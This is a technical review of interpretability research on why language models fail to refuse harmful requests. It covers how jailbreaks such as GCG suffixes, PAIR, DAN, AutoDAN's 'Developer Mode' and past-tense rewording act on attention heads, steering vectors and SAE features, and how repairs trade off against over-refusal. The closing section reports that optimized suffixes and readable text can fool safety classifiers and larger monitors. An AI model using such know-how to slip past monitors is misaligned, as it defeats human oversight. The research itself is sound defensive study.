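Some convergence near the reply is normal even among ordinary prompts. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) measured the effect of inserting a single harm-related word into a prompt. At the word's own position, 70% to 88% of the change in activations was specific to that word, and it barely predicted refusal (a correlation of about 0.2). Just before the reply, a component shared by many words predicted the change in refusal much better, with a correlation of 0.65. If unrelated words converge on one component, a similarity between two failures at that point is weak evidence of how either began.

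Researchers could use a transfer test to look for a shared cause earlier in the model, starting with the attention heads that contribute less to refusal under a GCG attack. If these heads also contribute less when the model accepts a plain harmful request, restoring their contribution on that request would test whether the two failures share components. If their contribution is already normal, they do not explain why the model accepts the plain request. Zhao and colleagues leave to future work how attention links the instruction token to the last template token, so their results do not show which outcome to expect.

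### Following both signals into the reply

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, extended the measurements from the prompt to the reply. They mainly studied Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and calculated the prompt directions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests. For the reply, they averaged activations over the first 32 tokens and defined two more directions:

reply harmfulness = average harmful reply − average harmless reply

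reply refusal = average refusal − average harmful reply

The original models would normally refuse the harmful requests, so the researchers obtained harmful replies by removing the refusal direction.

They then compared three successful jailbreaks in Llama. DAN, which assigns the model a persona, left the harmfulness reading high but suppressed refusal. PAIR, which rewrites the request, produced a negative harmfulness reading and an active refusal direction. CodeAttack, which hides the request in a programming task, left little of either signal. The attacks differed less in Qwen, where DAN and PAIR both had moderate to high readings on the two directions. The PAIR result in Llama shows that a model can comply while its measured refusal signal is active.

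During the reply, the harmfulness signal was strong for DAN and PAIR and moderate for CodeAttack. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognizes harmful content while producing it. The signal might instead reflect the subject of the text already written, because the direction comes from comparing harmful and harmless replies. The researchers also plotted each type of prompt at the token where its signal peaked, which makes the signals look stronger than they would at a typical token.

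HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling) is a training method based on these measurements. For a harmful prompt, it adds the following penalty:

penalty = max(0, 0.5 − harmfulness) + max(0, 0.5 − refusal)

Each term is a cosine similarity with the corresponding direction. If harmfulness is 0.6 and refusal is 0.1, the penalty is 0.4, all due to the weak refusal signal. A similar penalty applies to the reply. For harmless prompts, training pushes both signals towards zero or below. The method also trains the model on refusals and penalizes changes to its ordinary replies.

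An AI judge rated the harmfulness of replies to four kinds of jailbreak, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. HARC reduced average harmfulness from 0.430 to 0.092 in Llama and from 0.632 to 0.133 in Qwen. It also reduced wrongful refusals on XSTest, from 10.9% to 3.5% in Llama and from 9.1% to 2.6% in Qwen. To show which parts of HARC produced the improvement, the next table gives average harmfulness on three of the attacks for versions with some parts removed.

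| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.492 | 0.631 |
| Refusal examples and protection of ordinary replies | 0.233 | 0.400 |
| The same, with the penalty on the prompt | 0.120 | 0.147 |
| The same, with the penalty on the reply | 0.113 | 0.217 |
| Full HARC | 0.120 | 0.173 |

Refusal examples account for more than half of the improvement in Llama and about half in Qwen, and the penalties add most of the rest. Using both penalties worked no better against these attacks than using the better one alone, although it gave the fewest wrongful refusals. Despite the method's name, the formula raises the two signals separately and doesn't require one to cause the other. The improvement therefore doesn't show that a broken link between harmfulness and refusal caused the original failures.

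Chua and colleagues left out GCG because earlier research had already analysed it, and they tested robustness on jailbreaks instead of plain requests that the models accepted. Their method still suggests a useful experiment on failures that occur without an attack. If a model accepts a request despite a clear harmfulness signal, training that strengthens refusal when such signals are present should often prevent the failure. The training should help less with requests that produce no such signal, as it did with CodeAttack, whose harmfulness fell only from 0.350 to 0.290 in Llama and from 0.417 to 0.340 in Qwen. Testing the trained models on SORRY-Bench requests that the original models accepted would show whether the training affects the two groups differently.

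## Whether different kinds of jailbreak change the same components

Readable jailbreaks are closer to ordinary inputs than optimized suffixes are. A user might ask about a crime in the past tense, or as part of a story, without meaning to attack the model, but would not type a GCG suffix by accident. If suffixes and readable jailbreaks worked through the same components, a component found with a suffix would be more likely to matter when the model fails on ordinary inputs. Studies that compare many jailbreaks have reached opposite conclusions about whether the components are the same, partly because the studies compared different things.

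### Steering vectors that work across jailbreaks

*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) provides the main evidence for a common mechanism. It tests whether reversing the internal effect of one jailbreak also stops others, using 352 harmful requests and 26 types of jailbreak. Most of the experiments were on four chat models that are fairly easy to jailbreak: Vicuna 7B and 13B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B. Some were repeated on three Llama models that resist most of the attacks.

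1. For each type of jailbreak, they ran the model on the same requests with and without the jailbreak. They stored the residual stream in a middle layer at the last token of the user's message.
2. They averaged the difference over 282 pairs to obtain a jailbreak vector for that type, and scaled all the vectors to the same length.
3. They took 20 successful attacks of each type that they had not used to calculate its vector. While the model processed these prompts and wrote its replies, they subtracted one of the vectors at every token position.

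The vectors for different jailbreaks pointed in fairly similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.49 to 0.66 depending on the model. Two control vectors were much less similar to the others. One represented happiness, and the other came from translating the requests into Italian, which did not jailbreak the models. Subtracting the vector for one type of jailbreak also stopped most attacks of other types.

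This also worked for GCG. GCG suffixes optimized for each request succeeded on about 86% of requests in the two Vicuna models, 59% in Qwen and 13% in MPT. In a preprint of the same title, Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky (2024) reported that subtracting the GCG vector reduced attack success to 0% in three models, while subtracting a random vector of the same length left it at 57% to 71%. Subtracting the random vector also tended to disrupt the text, whereas subtracting most jailbreak vectors led to a clear refusal.

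The vectors come from a middle layer, so they didn't have to be similar. However, each vector includes every difference between a jailbroken prompt and the plain request, including the effect of the extra text. The two control vectors don't test whether that effect explains the similarity, because neither comes from adding text to a request. A vector from a long but ineffective jailbreak would be a better control.

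Steering also shows only that a vector can restore refusal, as raising r does in the toy model, not what caused the jailbreak. In every model except MPT, the jailbreak vectors pointed partly away from a harmfulness vector, and adding that harmfulness vector made models refuse harmless questions. Subtracting a jailbreak vector therefore works partly by making the model more likely to refuse in general.

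A shared harmfulness component can't fully explain why the jailbreak vectors are similar, because removing it made them only slightly less alike. Ball and colleagues do not identify what else the vectors share. They found no clear relation between how much a jailbreak reduced the harmfulness signal and how often it succeeded.

### Seven attacks and two attention heads

He, Wang and colleagues, in *JailbreakScope*, looked at individual components instead of whole activation vectors. They compared seven attacks on two Llama-2 models, Llama-3-8B and two Vicuna models. For each component, they calculated a refusal score from its direct contribution to the logits of two words:

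refusal score = contribution to "Sorry" − contribution to "Sure"

The words differ between models. In Vicuna-7B, they are "Unfortunately" and "Title". The researchers chose them by training a probe to separate harmful from safe prompts, then picking the words that best matched the probe's direction.

This method is output attribution, which involves no patching. It measures what a component adds directly to the final logits, so a head that affects refusal only by influencing later components gets a score near zero. The method is therefore biased towards late layers. In Llama-2-7B, it identified one attention head in layer 21 that promotes refusal of harmful requests and one in layer 26 that promotes agreement with safe ones.

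He and colleagues chose these heads using prompts without attacks, then measured them under each jailbreak. The table shows the results for two models. A value of 1 is the refusal head's normal level on plain harmful requests, or the agreement head's normal level on safe requests.

| Prompt | Llama-2-7B, agreement head | Llama-2-7B, refusal head | Llama-3-8B, agreement head | Llama-3-8B, refusal head |
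|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe request | 1.00 | −0.08 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Plain harmful request | −0.02 | 1.00 | −0.34 | 1.00 |
| GCG | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| PAIR | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| ReNeLLM (request nested in another task) | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| CodeChameleon (request encoded in code) | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.43 |
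| AutoDAN | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.83 |
| GPTFuzz (altered handwritten templates) | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.87 |

He et al. conclude that all seven jailbreaks suppress refusal components and strengthen agreement components, but the effects vary in their figures. In Llama-2-7B, GCG left the refusal head at its normal level and acted almost entirely on the agreement head. AutoDAN lowered the refusal head somewhat and hardly changed the agreement head. DeepInception strongly affected both. Across all five models, GCG left the refusal head at 0.73 or above and raised the agreement head to at least 0.60.

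At these two heads, GCG in Llama-2-7B seems to act more like e in the toy model, which outweighs refusal, than like an attack that blocks the harm signal. But evidence from a single late head isn't enough to determine how the suffix works, because Yin and colleagues found that attacks also suppress early heads in the same model.

He and colleagues also found that the more a jailbreak shifted the two heads towards compliance, the more likely their probe was to classify the prompt as safe, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.79 across the models. The two measures are not independent, because the researchers used the probe's direction to choose the words and those words to choose the heads. In some successful attacks, the model first refused and then complied. For the same shift in the heads, the probe rated these prompts as less safe than those the model answered directly.

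Selecting heads using ordinary prompts helps an auditor because any effect that appears must involve a component that is also active without an attack. But a study that uses a fixed list of such heads can't find components that matter for only one jailbreak, so it is likely to find either components that the jailbreaks share or no components at all.

In *Circuit Discovery Helps To Detect LLM Jailbreaking*, Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues used a patching-based method, among others, to find circuits in Llama-2-7B that produce affirmative replies to jailbreaks. Disabling these circuits while the model predicted its first token reduced attack success by up to 80%. This causal evidence confirms that such components matter for the opening of the reply, though the effects of different attacks also have to converge there.

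### Predicting the success of an unfamiliar attack

If all jailbreaks worked in the same way, a classifier trained to recognize some kinds of successful attack should also recognize other kinds. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested this on 10,800 prompts, made up of 300 harmful requests, each in its original form and in 35 jailbroken versions. They ran the prompts on Gemma-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Ministral-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The overall attack success rate ranged from 4.8% for Llama-3.2 to 35.9% for Ministral.

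The researchers trained probes to predict, from the activation at the last prompt token, whether an attack would succeed. On new prompts from the same attacks, the probes were right 70% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For each of the ten most successful attacks, the researchers then trained probes without that attack's data and tested them on it. Average accuracy fell to between 41% and 64% in four of the models. It stayed higher, at 74% to 79%, only in Ministral, which had little safety training.

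Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit distinct features, but they acknowledge that universal features could exist in a form their probes can't detect. Their chart of the results labels the omitted attacks with numbers instead of names, so it doesn't identify a separate figure for GCG.

The drop in accuracy has at least two other possible explanations. Attacks differ greatly in how often they work, so a probe can predict success fairly well just by identifying the attack in the prompt, but this doesn't help with an attack that wasn't in its training data. The probes may also have learned something general but applied the wrong threshold to the new attack.

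The Gemma results illustrate the threshold problem. No attack succeeded on more than about 35% of requests in that model, and the test on each omitted attack appears to have used all of its prompts instead of a balanced sample. If so, a probe that always predicted failure would have been right at least about 65% of the time. The probes averaged only 47% to 61%, so they must have predicted many successes that never happened. A misplaced threshold could cause this even if the probes ranked the prompts in roughly the right order. Measuring how well they rank prompts within each omitted attack would show whether the signal they learned carries over to that attack.

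### A repair built around one jailbreak

In *ASGUARD*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) compared the components behind different attacks more directly. They mainly studied a jailbreak that rewrites a harmful request in the past tense, asking how people used to do something instead of how to do it. They searched for the attention heads responsible in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and OLMo-2-7B.

Their search method, edge attribution patching, uses gradients to estimate what patching each connection between components would do, which is much faster than patching every connection separately. In simplified form, the estimate is:

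estimated effect = (activation in one run − activation in the other) × gradient of the output measure

They averaged the gradient over 100 steps between the two runs to make the estimate more reliable. They applied the method to requests that the model refused in the present tense but accepted in the past tense, and separately to requests that it refused in both. They classed a head as vulnerable to the attack if it appeared only in the circuits for the accepted requests. The requests refused in both tenses serve a similar purpose to control suffixes, because the wording changes but the model still refuses.

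In Llama, Park and colleagues found 11 attention heads vulnerable to changes of tense, in layers 0 to 19. The same approach gave four heads for GCG, two in the first two layers and two in the last two. It gave two for LogiBreak, an attack that rewrites requests in formal logic. The only overlap was one head in layer 0, found for both tense changes and GCG.

The tense and GCG lists share one head, whereas random selections of the same lengths from the model's 1,024 heads would share about 0.04 on average. But the shared head is in layer 0 and may do basic processing that appears in many circuits. The lengths of the lists also depend on a threshold that the researchers varied, and Makou and colleagues showed in smaller models that circuits with low overlap can still share a mechanism.

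Switching off the 11 tense heads reduced the past-tense attack's success rate in Llama from 42% to 29%, while switching off random heads lowered it by only one or two percentage points. The heads therefore have a real but limited effect. To strengthen the intervention, Park and colleagues learned scaling factors for the heads' outputs that made the model refuse past-tense requests. They then trained the whole model on refusals with the scaling in place, and removed the scaling afterward. The full procedure reduced the attack's success rate to 8%.

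The repair for the change of tense also reduced the success of attacks that had played no part in it. GCG success fell from 15% to 1%, and LogiBreak success from 30% to 15%. Separate repairs, apparently built around the heads found for each of those attacks, reduced GCG success to 1% and LogiBreak success to 13%. The tense repair therefore worked about as well on GCG as one designed for GCG.

This is weaker evidence for a shared mechanism than it looks, because the repair also made the model refuse more in general. On harmless requests designed to provoke wrongful refusals, the refusal rate rose from 28.9% to 66.8%. When Park and colleagues applied the same procedure to ten random heads outside the tense circuits, the past-tense attack succeeded only 5% of the time, but wrongful refusals reached 89.0%. The procedure could therefore suppress the attack without the tense-circuit heads, although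 using those heads gave a better balance between blocking attacks and answering harmless requests. Park and colleagues did not report how the random-head repair performed against GCG. If it also stopped nearly all GCG attacks, the successful transfer would show only that a more cautious model resists more attacks.

### A common shift with separate causes

The evidence for common and for separate mechanisms is compatible if different jailbreaks have different early effects that lead to the same shift towards compliance. Suppose the change in activations caused by an attack has three parts, namely its effect on refusal, a feature of suffixes and a feature of past-tense wording:

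GCG vector = (−1, 1, 0)

past-tense vector = (−1, 0, 1)

The cosine similarity between these vectors is 0.5, about the lowest average that Ball and colleagues found. Subtracting the past-tense vector from the change caused by GCG gives (0, 1, −1). The first entry shows that the refusal signal is back to normal, so the attack fails, but the second shows that the part specific to GCG remains. An auditor could therefore stop GCG with a vector from another jailbreak without learning what in the suffix caused the shift.

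The choice of comparison also affects what each study can find. Ball and colleagues compared jailbroken prompts with plain requests, so their vectors include any weakening of refusal that effective jailbreaks share. Kirch and colleagues compared successful attacks with failed ones, which can miss a large shift present in both groups, as can patching between failed and successful suffixes.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2026) studied when optimized suffixes transfer. Transfer success correlated with how strongly a suffix pushed activations away from the refusal direction and with how far it moved them in directions perpendicular to refusal. So these suffixes, too, measurably affect the common signal, and they have other effects that the refusal direction doesn't capture.

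Park and colleagues' circuits also contained both shared and specific parts. The heads that appeared whether or not the past-tense attack succeeded often matched those that a separate method identified as important to safety in general. That method rarely found the heads specific to the change of tense. In Llama-3.1, the tense-specific heads are all in layer 19 or earlier, while the heads that He and colleagues found in Llama-2-7B are in layers 21 and 26. Because the models are different, this difference in layer position is only suggestive.

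No study has tested the whole sequence in one model with the same requests. A researcher could do so by patching a late component shared by GCG and past-tense attacks and, separately, the early heads specific to each. If the account is right, patching the late component should restore refusal under both attacks, while patching the early heads specific to one attack should restore refusal only under that attack.

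### Similarity to failures without an attack

Even if all jailbreaks shared a mechanism, it might not be involved in ordinary failures, where a model accepts a harmful request without an attack. Most of these studies did not measure such failures. Ball and colleagues excluded from their steering experiments any plain requests that the models accepted. The study by He and colleagues compared jailbreaks with plain harmful requests and safe ones, but did not separately examine the plain harmful requests that the models accepted.

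Kirch and colleagues partially tested this by using their probes to steer the models away from activations associated with successful jailbreaks while the models responded to 100 plain harmful requests. On average, the models complied with 21.0% of the requests without steering and 4.8% when steered with the most effective kind of probe. The effect varied greatly between models. Compliance fell from 45% to 1% in Ministral, from 21% to 0% in Gemma and from 14% to 2% in Llama-3.2, but only from 11% to 9% in Llama-3.1 and from 14% to 12% in Qwen.

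In three models, features associated with successful jailbreaks also affected failures on plain requests. The probes were trained on many attacks, so this doesn't show that GCG alone would have revealed the same features. The dataset also included the unmodified requests, so the probes may have learned about plain failures directly. The researchers selected steering settings that preserved MMLU scores, but MMLU doesn't measure whether the models began to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

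ASGuard also measured failures on plain requests, using a collection of toxic prompts. Llama refused 88.5% of these prompts before the past-tense repair and 96.4% after it. Repairing random heads instead raised the rate to 98.9%, so the improvement is not evidence that the tense heads cause failures on plain requests.

The change of tense is close to an ordinary failure, like the weakness n in the toy model. An auditor who looked only at GCG in Llama-3.1 would have found four heads and missed ten of the 11 tied to the change of tense. This is the most direct evidence in these studies against using a suffix as a stand-in, although it depends on comparing lists of heads. A transfer test would restore the normal activity of the four GCG heads while the model answers past-tense requests that it wrongly accepts. If refusals returned without a similar rise in refusals of harmless past-tense questions,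 the suffix would have located something useful despite the small overlap.

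## Restoring refusal in single jailbreaks by patching

Vectors and circuits averaged over many prompts describe a type of jailbreak, but an auditor may need to know why a particular prompt succeeded. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) introduces LOCA (local, causal explanations) for this purpose. LOCA patches directly between a request that the model refuses and a jailbroken version that it answers, to find a small set of changes to the jailbroken run that restores refusal.

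### Features from a sparse autoencoder

Copying whole vectors from the refused run could restore the refusal, but it would reveal little about what the vectors contain. LOCA copies one direction at a time instead, and takes the directions from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a small network that researchers train on a model's activations at one layer. It works in two steps:

feature strengths = φ(W_e × activation + b_e)

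reconstruction = W_d × feature strengths + b_d

The first step uses a non-linear function φ to turn the activation into a long list of feature strengths. The second rebuilds the activation by adding up one fixed direction per feature, each multiplied by that feature's strength. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes using many features at once, so only a few are active on any token. Researchers then label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. The label is an inference from examples, and changing the feature can have effects one wouldn't expect from the label.

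To patch along a direction v of length 1, LOCA replaces only the part of the jailbroken vector that lies along v:

new vector = jailbroken vector + (refused vector · v − jailbroken vector · v) v

If v is (1, 0), the jailbroken vector is (3, 4) and the refused vector is (1, 7), the patched vector is (1, 4). This calculation uses the SAE's directions but not the feature strengths the SAE computes in its first step. SAE directions overlap, so a patch can change a vector along a feature's direction even when that feature is inactive in both runs. The feature's label would then poorly describe what the patch changed.

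### Matching tokens between unequal prompts

A jailbroken prompt can be hundreds of tokens longer than the original request, so LOCA needs a rule for matching activations between the two. The opening markers and system text are the same in both prompts and need no patching. The template tokens at the end match one to one. For the user's message, LOCA repeats or skips the original request's activation vectors until there is one for each token in the jailbroken message. If the request has 10 tokens and the jailbreak has 30, each request token supplies the replacement vector for three jailbreak tokens.

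This rule would pair the wrong tokens when the jailbreak is an optimized suffix. Suppose a 10-token suffix follows a 10-token request. LOCA spreads the request's vectors over 20 positions, so it pairs the last token of the request in the jailbroken run with the fifth token of the same request in the refused run. The request's activations are identical in the two runs, but LOCA could find a difference between the mispaired tokens and report a patch on the request as part of the explanation. Pairing each request token with itself would avoid this.

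Kumar and Ahuja call their matching rule arbitrary and tested two alternatives in Llama. One paired instruction tokens at random, and the other paired those with the most similar vectors. All three rules worked about equally well. Kumar and Ahuja suggest that most tokens of a harmful request carry similar safety-related information, so any of them can serve as a donor. If so, a patch on an instruction token inserts a general signal from a refused request instead of restoring what the jailbreak removed from that token. This is closer to steering than to ordinary patching. Patches on template tokens don't have this problem because each template token has an exact counterpart.

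### Choosing the patches

LOCA measures progress by comparing the probabilities of the reply's first token in the two runs. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Testing every patch directly would take far too long. The SAE for Llama has more than 125,000 features and a long jailbreak has hundreds of tokens, which makes tens of millions of possible patches in a single layer. LOCA therefore estimates the effect of patching token i along direction v:

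estimated change in KL = (gradient of KL at token i · v) × ((refused vector − jailbroken vector) · v)

The first factor is how fast the divergence changes as the vector moves along v, and the second is how far the patch would move it. With a slope of −0.8 and a distance of 1.5, the patch should reduce the divergence by 1.2. The search then runs as follows:

1. Calculate the estimate for every token and feature in one layer.
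2. Apply the patch with the most negative estimate.
3. Run the rest of the model again and recalculate the gradient, because the patch may have altered what other patches would do.
4. Repeat until the model refuses or the number of patches reaches a limit, which was 20 in the experiments.

Across 28,000 patches in Llama, the estimated and actual changes correlated at 0.81. The estimates were least accurate in layer 3, the earliest layer tested, where many computations lie between the patch and the output.

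### How many changes restored refusal

Kumar and Ahuja took their prompts from the 35-method dataset of Kirch and colleagues and set aside a random fifth for testing. For each model, they kept only pairs in which the original request failed and the jailbreak succeeded, according to an automatic grader.

| Model | Eligible pairs | Layer at which refusal reliably returned | Average number of patches |
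|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 225 | 7 | 6 to 8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 438 (140 tested) | 36 | 9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 334 | 10 | 12 |
| Qwen | 222 | 22 | 10 |

The success rate reached 100% at layer 7 in Llama and layer 38 in Gemma-3. Two earlier methods for finding refusal features often failed even after 20 patches. Both methods average the gradient over all tokens and choose every patch at the start. LOCA also did worse in Gemma-2 when Kumar and Ahuja gave it these properties, so its advantage comes at least partly from treating tokens separately and recalculating after each patch.

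The scoring also favours LOCA. A run counts as a refusal if its first token matches the first token of the original refusal, and LOCA searches for patches that reproduce those first-token probabilities. One of the earlier methods instead targets the refusal direction in a middle layer. Kumar and Ahuja also graded full replies to 50 Llama prompts, and LOCA still stopped more jailbreaks than the other methods at every layer tested. But they applied all 20 patches before grading, so the check doesn't show that the first six or so are enough for a complete refusal.

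First tokens are also unreliable for some jailbreaks. The jailbroken reply began with the same word as the refusal in 10.0% of eligible pairs in Llama and 5.5% in Gemma-2, mostly for a few types of jailbreak. In one example, the prompt asked for several pieces of writing numbered with Roman numerals, so the reply began with "I", which matched the "I" of "I cannot". Such a pair counts as a refusal before any patching, and LOCA has little divergence to reduce.

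### From the request to the template tokens

In layer 3 of Llama, LOCA mostly selected tokens in the user's message. In layer 7 it showed no strong preference, and by layer 15 it favoured the template tokens, though it still chose some from the message. Results in Gemma-2 were similar.

Some of this shift is predictable from the architecture. In early layers, the template tokens contain little information from the message, so there is little difference to copy and the second factor in LOCA's estimate is small. In late layers, the paths to the first token of the reply converge at the last template token. The shift is therefore weak evidence about refusal in particular, but the layers at which it happens are informative, and they match the middle-layer refusal signals that other researchers found.

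Kumar and Ahuja also report that LOCA almost exclusively chose punctuation in the middle layers. They classify every template token as punctuation, so the move to the template accounts for much of this result.

### A case study of "Developer Mode"

Kumar and Ahuja examined one AutoDAN jailbreak in Llama to see whether such patches can be read as an explanation. The prompt tells the model that it is in a privileged "Developer Mode" and asks how to acquire firearms illegally. They ran LOCA separately on two layers and looked up what usually activates each feature it selected.

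| Layer | Patched token | What usually activates the feature | Change | KL afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | "assistant" in the template | Harmful requests | +1.50 | 0.77 |
| 11 | Punctuation late in the message | Requests for code | −1.48 | 0.04 |
| 3 | Part of "fabricating" | Generic text, with no clear pattern | −0.79 | 4.03 |
| 3 | "assistant" in the template | Newsletters, cookies and logins | −0.39 | 2.71 |
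| 3 | The same punctuation as in layer 11 | Full stops in text about chemical companies | −0.87 | 0.99 |
| 3 | An earlier full stop | Full stops in text about chemical companies | −1.20 | 0.77 |
| 3 | The marker that ends the user's turn | Harmless questions | +0.70 | 0.40 |

According to Kumar and Ahuja, the jailbreak suppressed a feature associated with harmful requests and made the prompt look like a harmless coding task. The two patches in layer 11 make this account plausible. The first is stronger evidence because it patches a template token, where the match is exact, along a feature obviously connected to refusal.

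The account from layer 3 is much less convincing. Kumar and Ahuja interpret the first patch as evidence that the model considered it harmless to fabricate information, but the feature responds to generic text and has no clear pattern. More seriously, the last patch restores refusal by strengthening a feature for harmless questions. They had concluded that the jailbreak works by strengthening harmless concepts, so this patch should have made refusal less likely. They acknowledge that they probably misread the feature. Still, both layers led to two of the same tokens, so the token locations may be more reliable than the feature labels.

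The restored refusal still needs checking, because some "Developer Mode" prompts ask for a normal answer followed by an unrestricted one. In another of Kumar and Ahuja's examples, the unpatched model first declined, then complied under the second heading. A first token that begins a refusal might therefore restore refusal only in the first half of such a reply.

### Repairing a run and explaining it

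Suppose a model refuses when a score is above 0, and a plain harmful request scores 4. A jailbreak weakens two signals, A and B, each of which lowers the score by 3, to a total of −2. Restoring either signal alone raises the score to 1, so the model refuses again. A search for the smallest repair would return only one of them, perhaps the one with the slightly larger estimated effect, although the jailbreak works only because it weakens both. Copying the weakened A into the plain request would lower its score only from 4 to 1, and the model would still refuse.

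Chowdhury and colleagues found an asymmetry of this kind in role-play jailbreaks of Llama-3.1-8B. When they replaced the outputs of three attention heads in layer 15 with those from a prompt without the fictional scenario, harmful compliance fell by 56.2 percentage points. Copying the heads' outputs in the other direction raised it by only 20.5 points. For the task instructions that followed the request, patching three heads in layer 12 reduced compliance by 29.5 points, but the reverse patch raised it by 1.2. Patching the layer-12 heads can therefore restore refusal in many runs, but the changes in their outputs are far from sufficient to cause the jailbreak.

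LOCA copies feature values only from the refused run to the jailbroken run. A reverse experiment would copy the jailbroken values of the selected features into the refused run. If the model then complied, this would show that changing these features can produce the jailbreak as well as undo it. If the model still refused, the jailbreak might need additional changes or work in some other way.

A short list of patches may also be one of several that would work. LOCA never removes a patch after choosing it, so a smaller set may exist, and some early patches may be unnecessary by the end. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2026), which searched for SAE features involved in refusal, found redundant features that stay dormant until others are suppressed. Repeating LOCA with its first choice excluded would show how easily another set can replace the original.

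The small number of patches is less surprising given the size of the search. A commenter on *Do we need sparsity afterall*, a LessWrong post that ranks neurons in a similar way, objected that sorting by gradient would find a small influential set even among random neurons. The author replied that the ranking also accounts for how much each neuron differs between two closely matched prompts. LOCA does this too, but its prompts are often not closely matched, and it can choose from millions of candidates. Running the same search over random directions would show how much of LOCA's efficiency comes from the SAE features.

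None of these checks would explain why the model is vulnerable. They might show that a jailbreak suppressed a feature for harmful requests, but not why "Developer Mode" has that effect or why training didn't prevent it. They also wouldn't show whether the same feature is weak when the model accepts a plain harmful request.

### Whether the repair is selective

Chowdhury and colleagues found that shifting activations to counteract the fictional scenario also increased refusals of matched harmless requests, by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma.

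In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) developed a test for such side effects. They collected 400 harmful prompts that eight open models had answered, 50 for each model. For each prompt, they generated 19 harmful variants, such as paraphrases and translations, and 10 harmless neighbours. Half of the neighbours kept the prompt's structure, and the others reused its alarming words. A selective repair should make the model refuse the harmful prompts while still answering the harmless ones.

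The four repairs they tested are all steering methods based on a refusal direction, although they call them activation patching. AST adds the direction for every prompt, while CAST adds it only when the prompt's activations meet a condition. AdaSteer adjusts the steering strength according to a harmfulness signal, and AlphaSteer learns constraints intended to protect ordinary answers. The table gives percentages for two of the models.

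| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, harmful refused | Llama-3.1-8B, harmless answered | Gemma-3-4B, harmful refused | Gemma-3-4B, harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.2 | 97.1 | 18.2 | 98.8 |
| AlphaSteer | 87.7 | 73.8 | 65.8 | 94.8 |
| AdaSteer | 88.5 | 65.3 | 87.6 | 86.7 |
| AST | 88.4 | 47.8 | 87.1 | 28.4 |
| CAST | 81.5 | 70.8 | 58.5 | 76.8 |

Three of the methods made Llama refuse nearly the same share of harmful prompts, but the share of harmless neighbours it answered ranged from 47.8% to 73.8%. General capability tests can miss this over-refusal. CAST lowered Llama's MMLU score by only 0.07 points but reduced the share of harmless neighbours answered by 26.3 points.

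These figures don't measure LOCA, which uses fewer patches and applies them at particular tokens. An equivalent test of LOCA would put a harmless request into the same jailbreak text and apply the same patches. If the model refused that request too, the patches would be causing refusal whether or not the request was harmful. It would also be useful to take the donor activations from a harmless request, since Kwon found that such a patch can restore refusal merely by interrupting the attack.

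PatchBench could also be used to test whether features found with jailbreaks matter in ordinary failures. The paper's two printed examples are plain harmful questions with no jailbreak text, so at least some failures in the collection occurred without an attack. Without steering, Llama refused 31.2% of the harmful prompts in these groups, or about six of the 20 in an average group. Many failures should therefore have a closely related prompt that the model refuses and that can serve as a donor, which the accepted requests studied by Zhao and colleagues largely lacked. A researcher could take features that LOCA found with jailbreaks and patch them, at the template tokens, from a refused variant into the accepted original. The features would matter in ordinary failures too if patching them restored refusals more often than patching randomly chosen features, and the model still answered the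 harmless neighbours.

### Few optimized suffixes in the results

LOCA's averages provide little information about optimized suffixes because Kumar and Ahuja don't report separate results for GCG. They chart the mix of jailbreak types without giving counts, but only 300 of the dataset's 10,800 prompts are from GCG, so a random fifth would contain about 60. The evaluation could include only the GCG prompts that succeeded where the plain request failed.

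The number that did is probably much smaller. Kirch and colleagues did not tailor their attacks to each model, and in an early version of their study, GCG succeeded on only 10% of requests in Gemma-7B. A similar rate in Llama would leave about six GCG prompts among the 225 eligible pairs. Even if LOCA had worked unusually well or badly on all six, the average would have stayed almost the same. The case study doesn't show how LOCA performs on gradient-optimized prompts either, since it uses AutoDAN, which doesn't use gradients to choose tokens.

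Suffixes may also be harder to interpret with SAE features. The Gemma-2 SAEs were trained on the base model's activations for web pages, code and scientific text. The Llama SAEs were also trained on chats and examples of misaligned behaviour, and Kumar and Ahuja found their features easier to interpret. But *Between the Bars* (2024) reports that gradient-based jailbreaks are far from a model's normal inputs, even compared with prompts of very similar meaning. A feature that responds to code in ordinary text could respond to an unreadable suffix for a different reason. The same study found that these jailbreaks change activations in a structured way, so features might still separate them from other prompts even where their usual labels are misleading.

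LOCA would be more informative about suffixes if the refused run contained a control suffix of the same length, so that every token had an exact counterpart. A researcher could then compare the selected features across many suffixes and requests, and use the recurring ones in a transfer test.

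## Optimized suffixes against safety classifiers

Developers often run a safety classifier alongside a chat model to flag harmful prompts or replies. A GCG attack on the classifier searches for a suffix that makes it score harmful text as safe. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors*, an ICML 2026 workshop study, used patching to trace how such suffixes work in four classifiers of the BERT family, small language models that analyse text instead of generating it. Independently optimized attacks converged on a small set of MLP neurons whose responses the researchers could interpret. Using those interpretations, they wrote readable text that exploited the same weaknesses and also misled much larger safety monitors. This is the strongest support from any suffix experiment for the view that an optimized string can expose something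 a model has learned.

### Estimating many patches with one gradient

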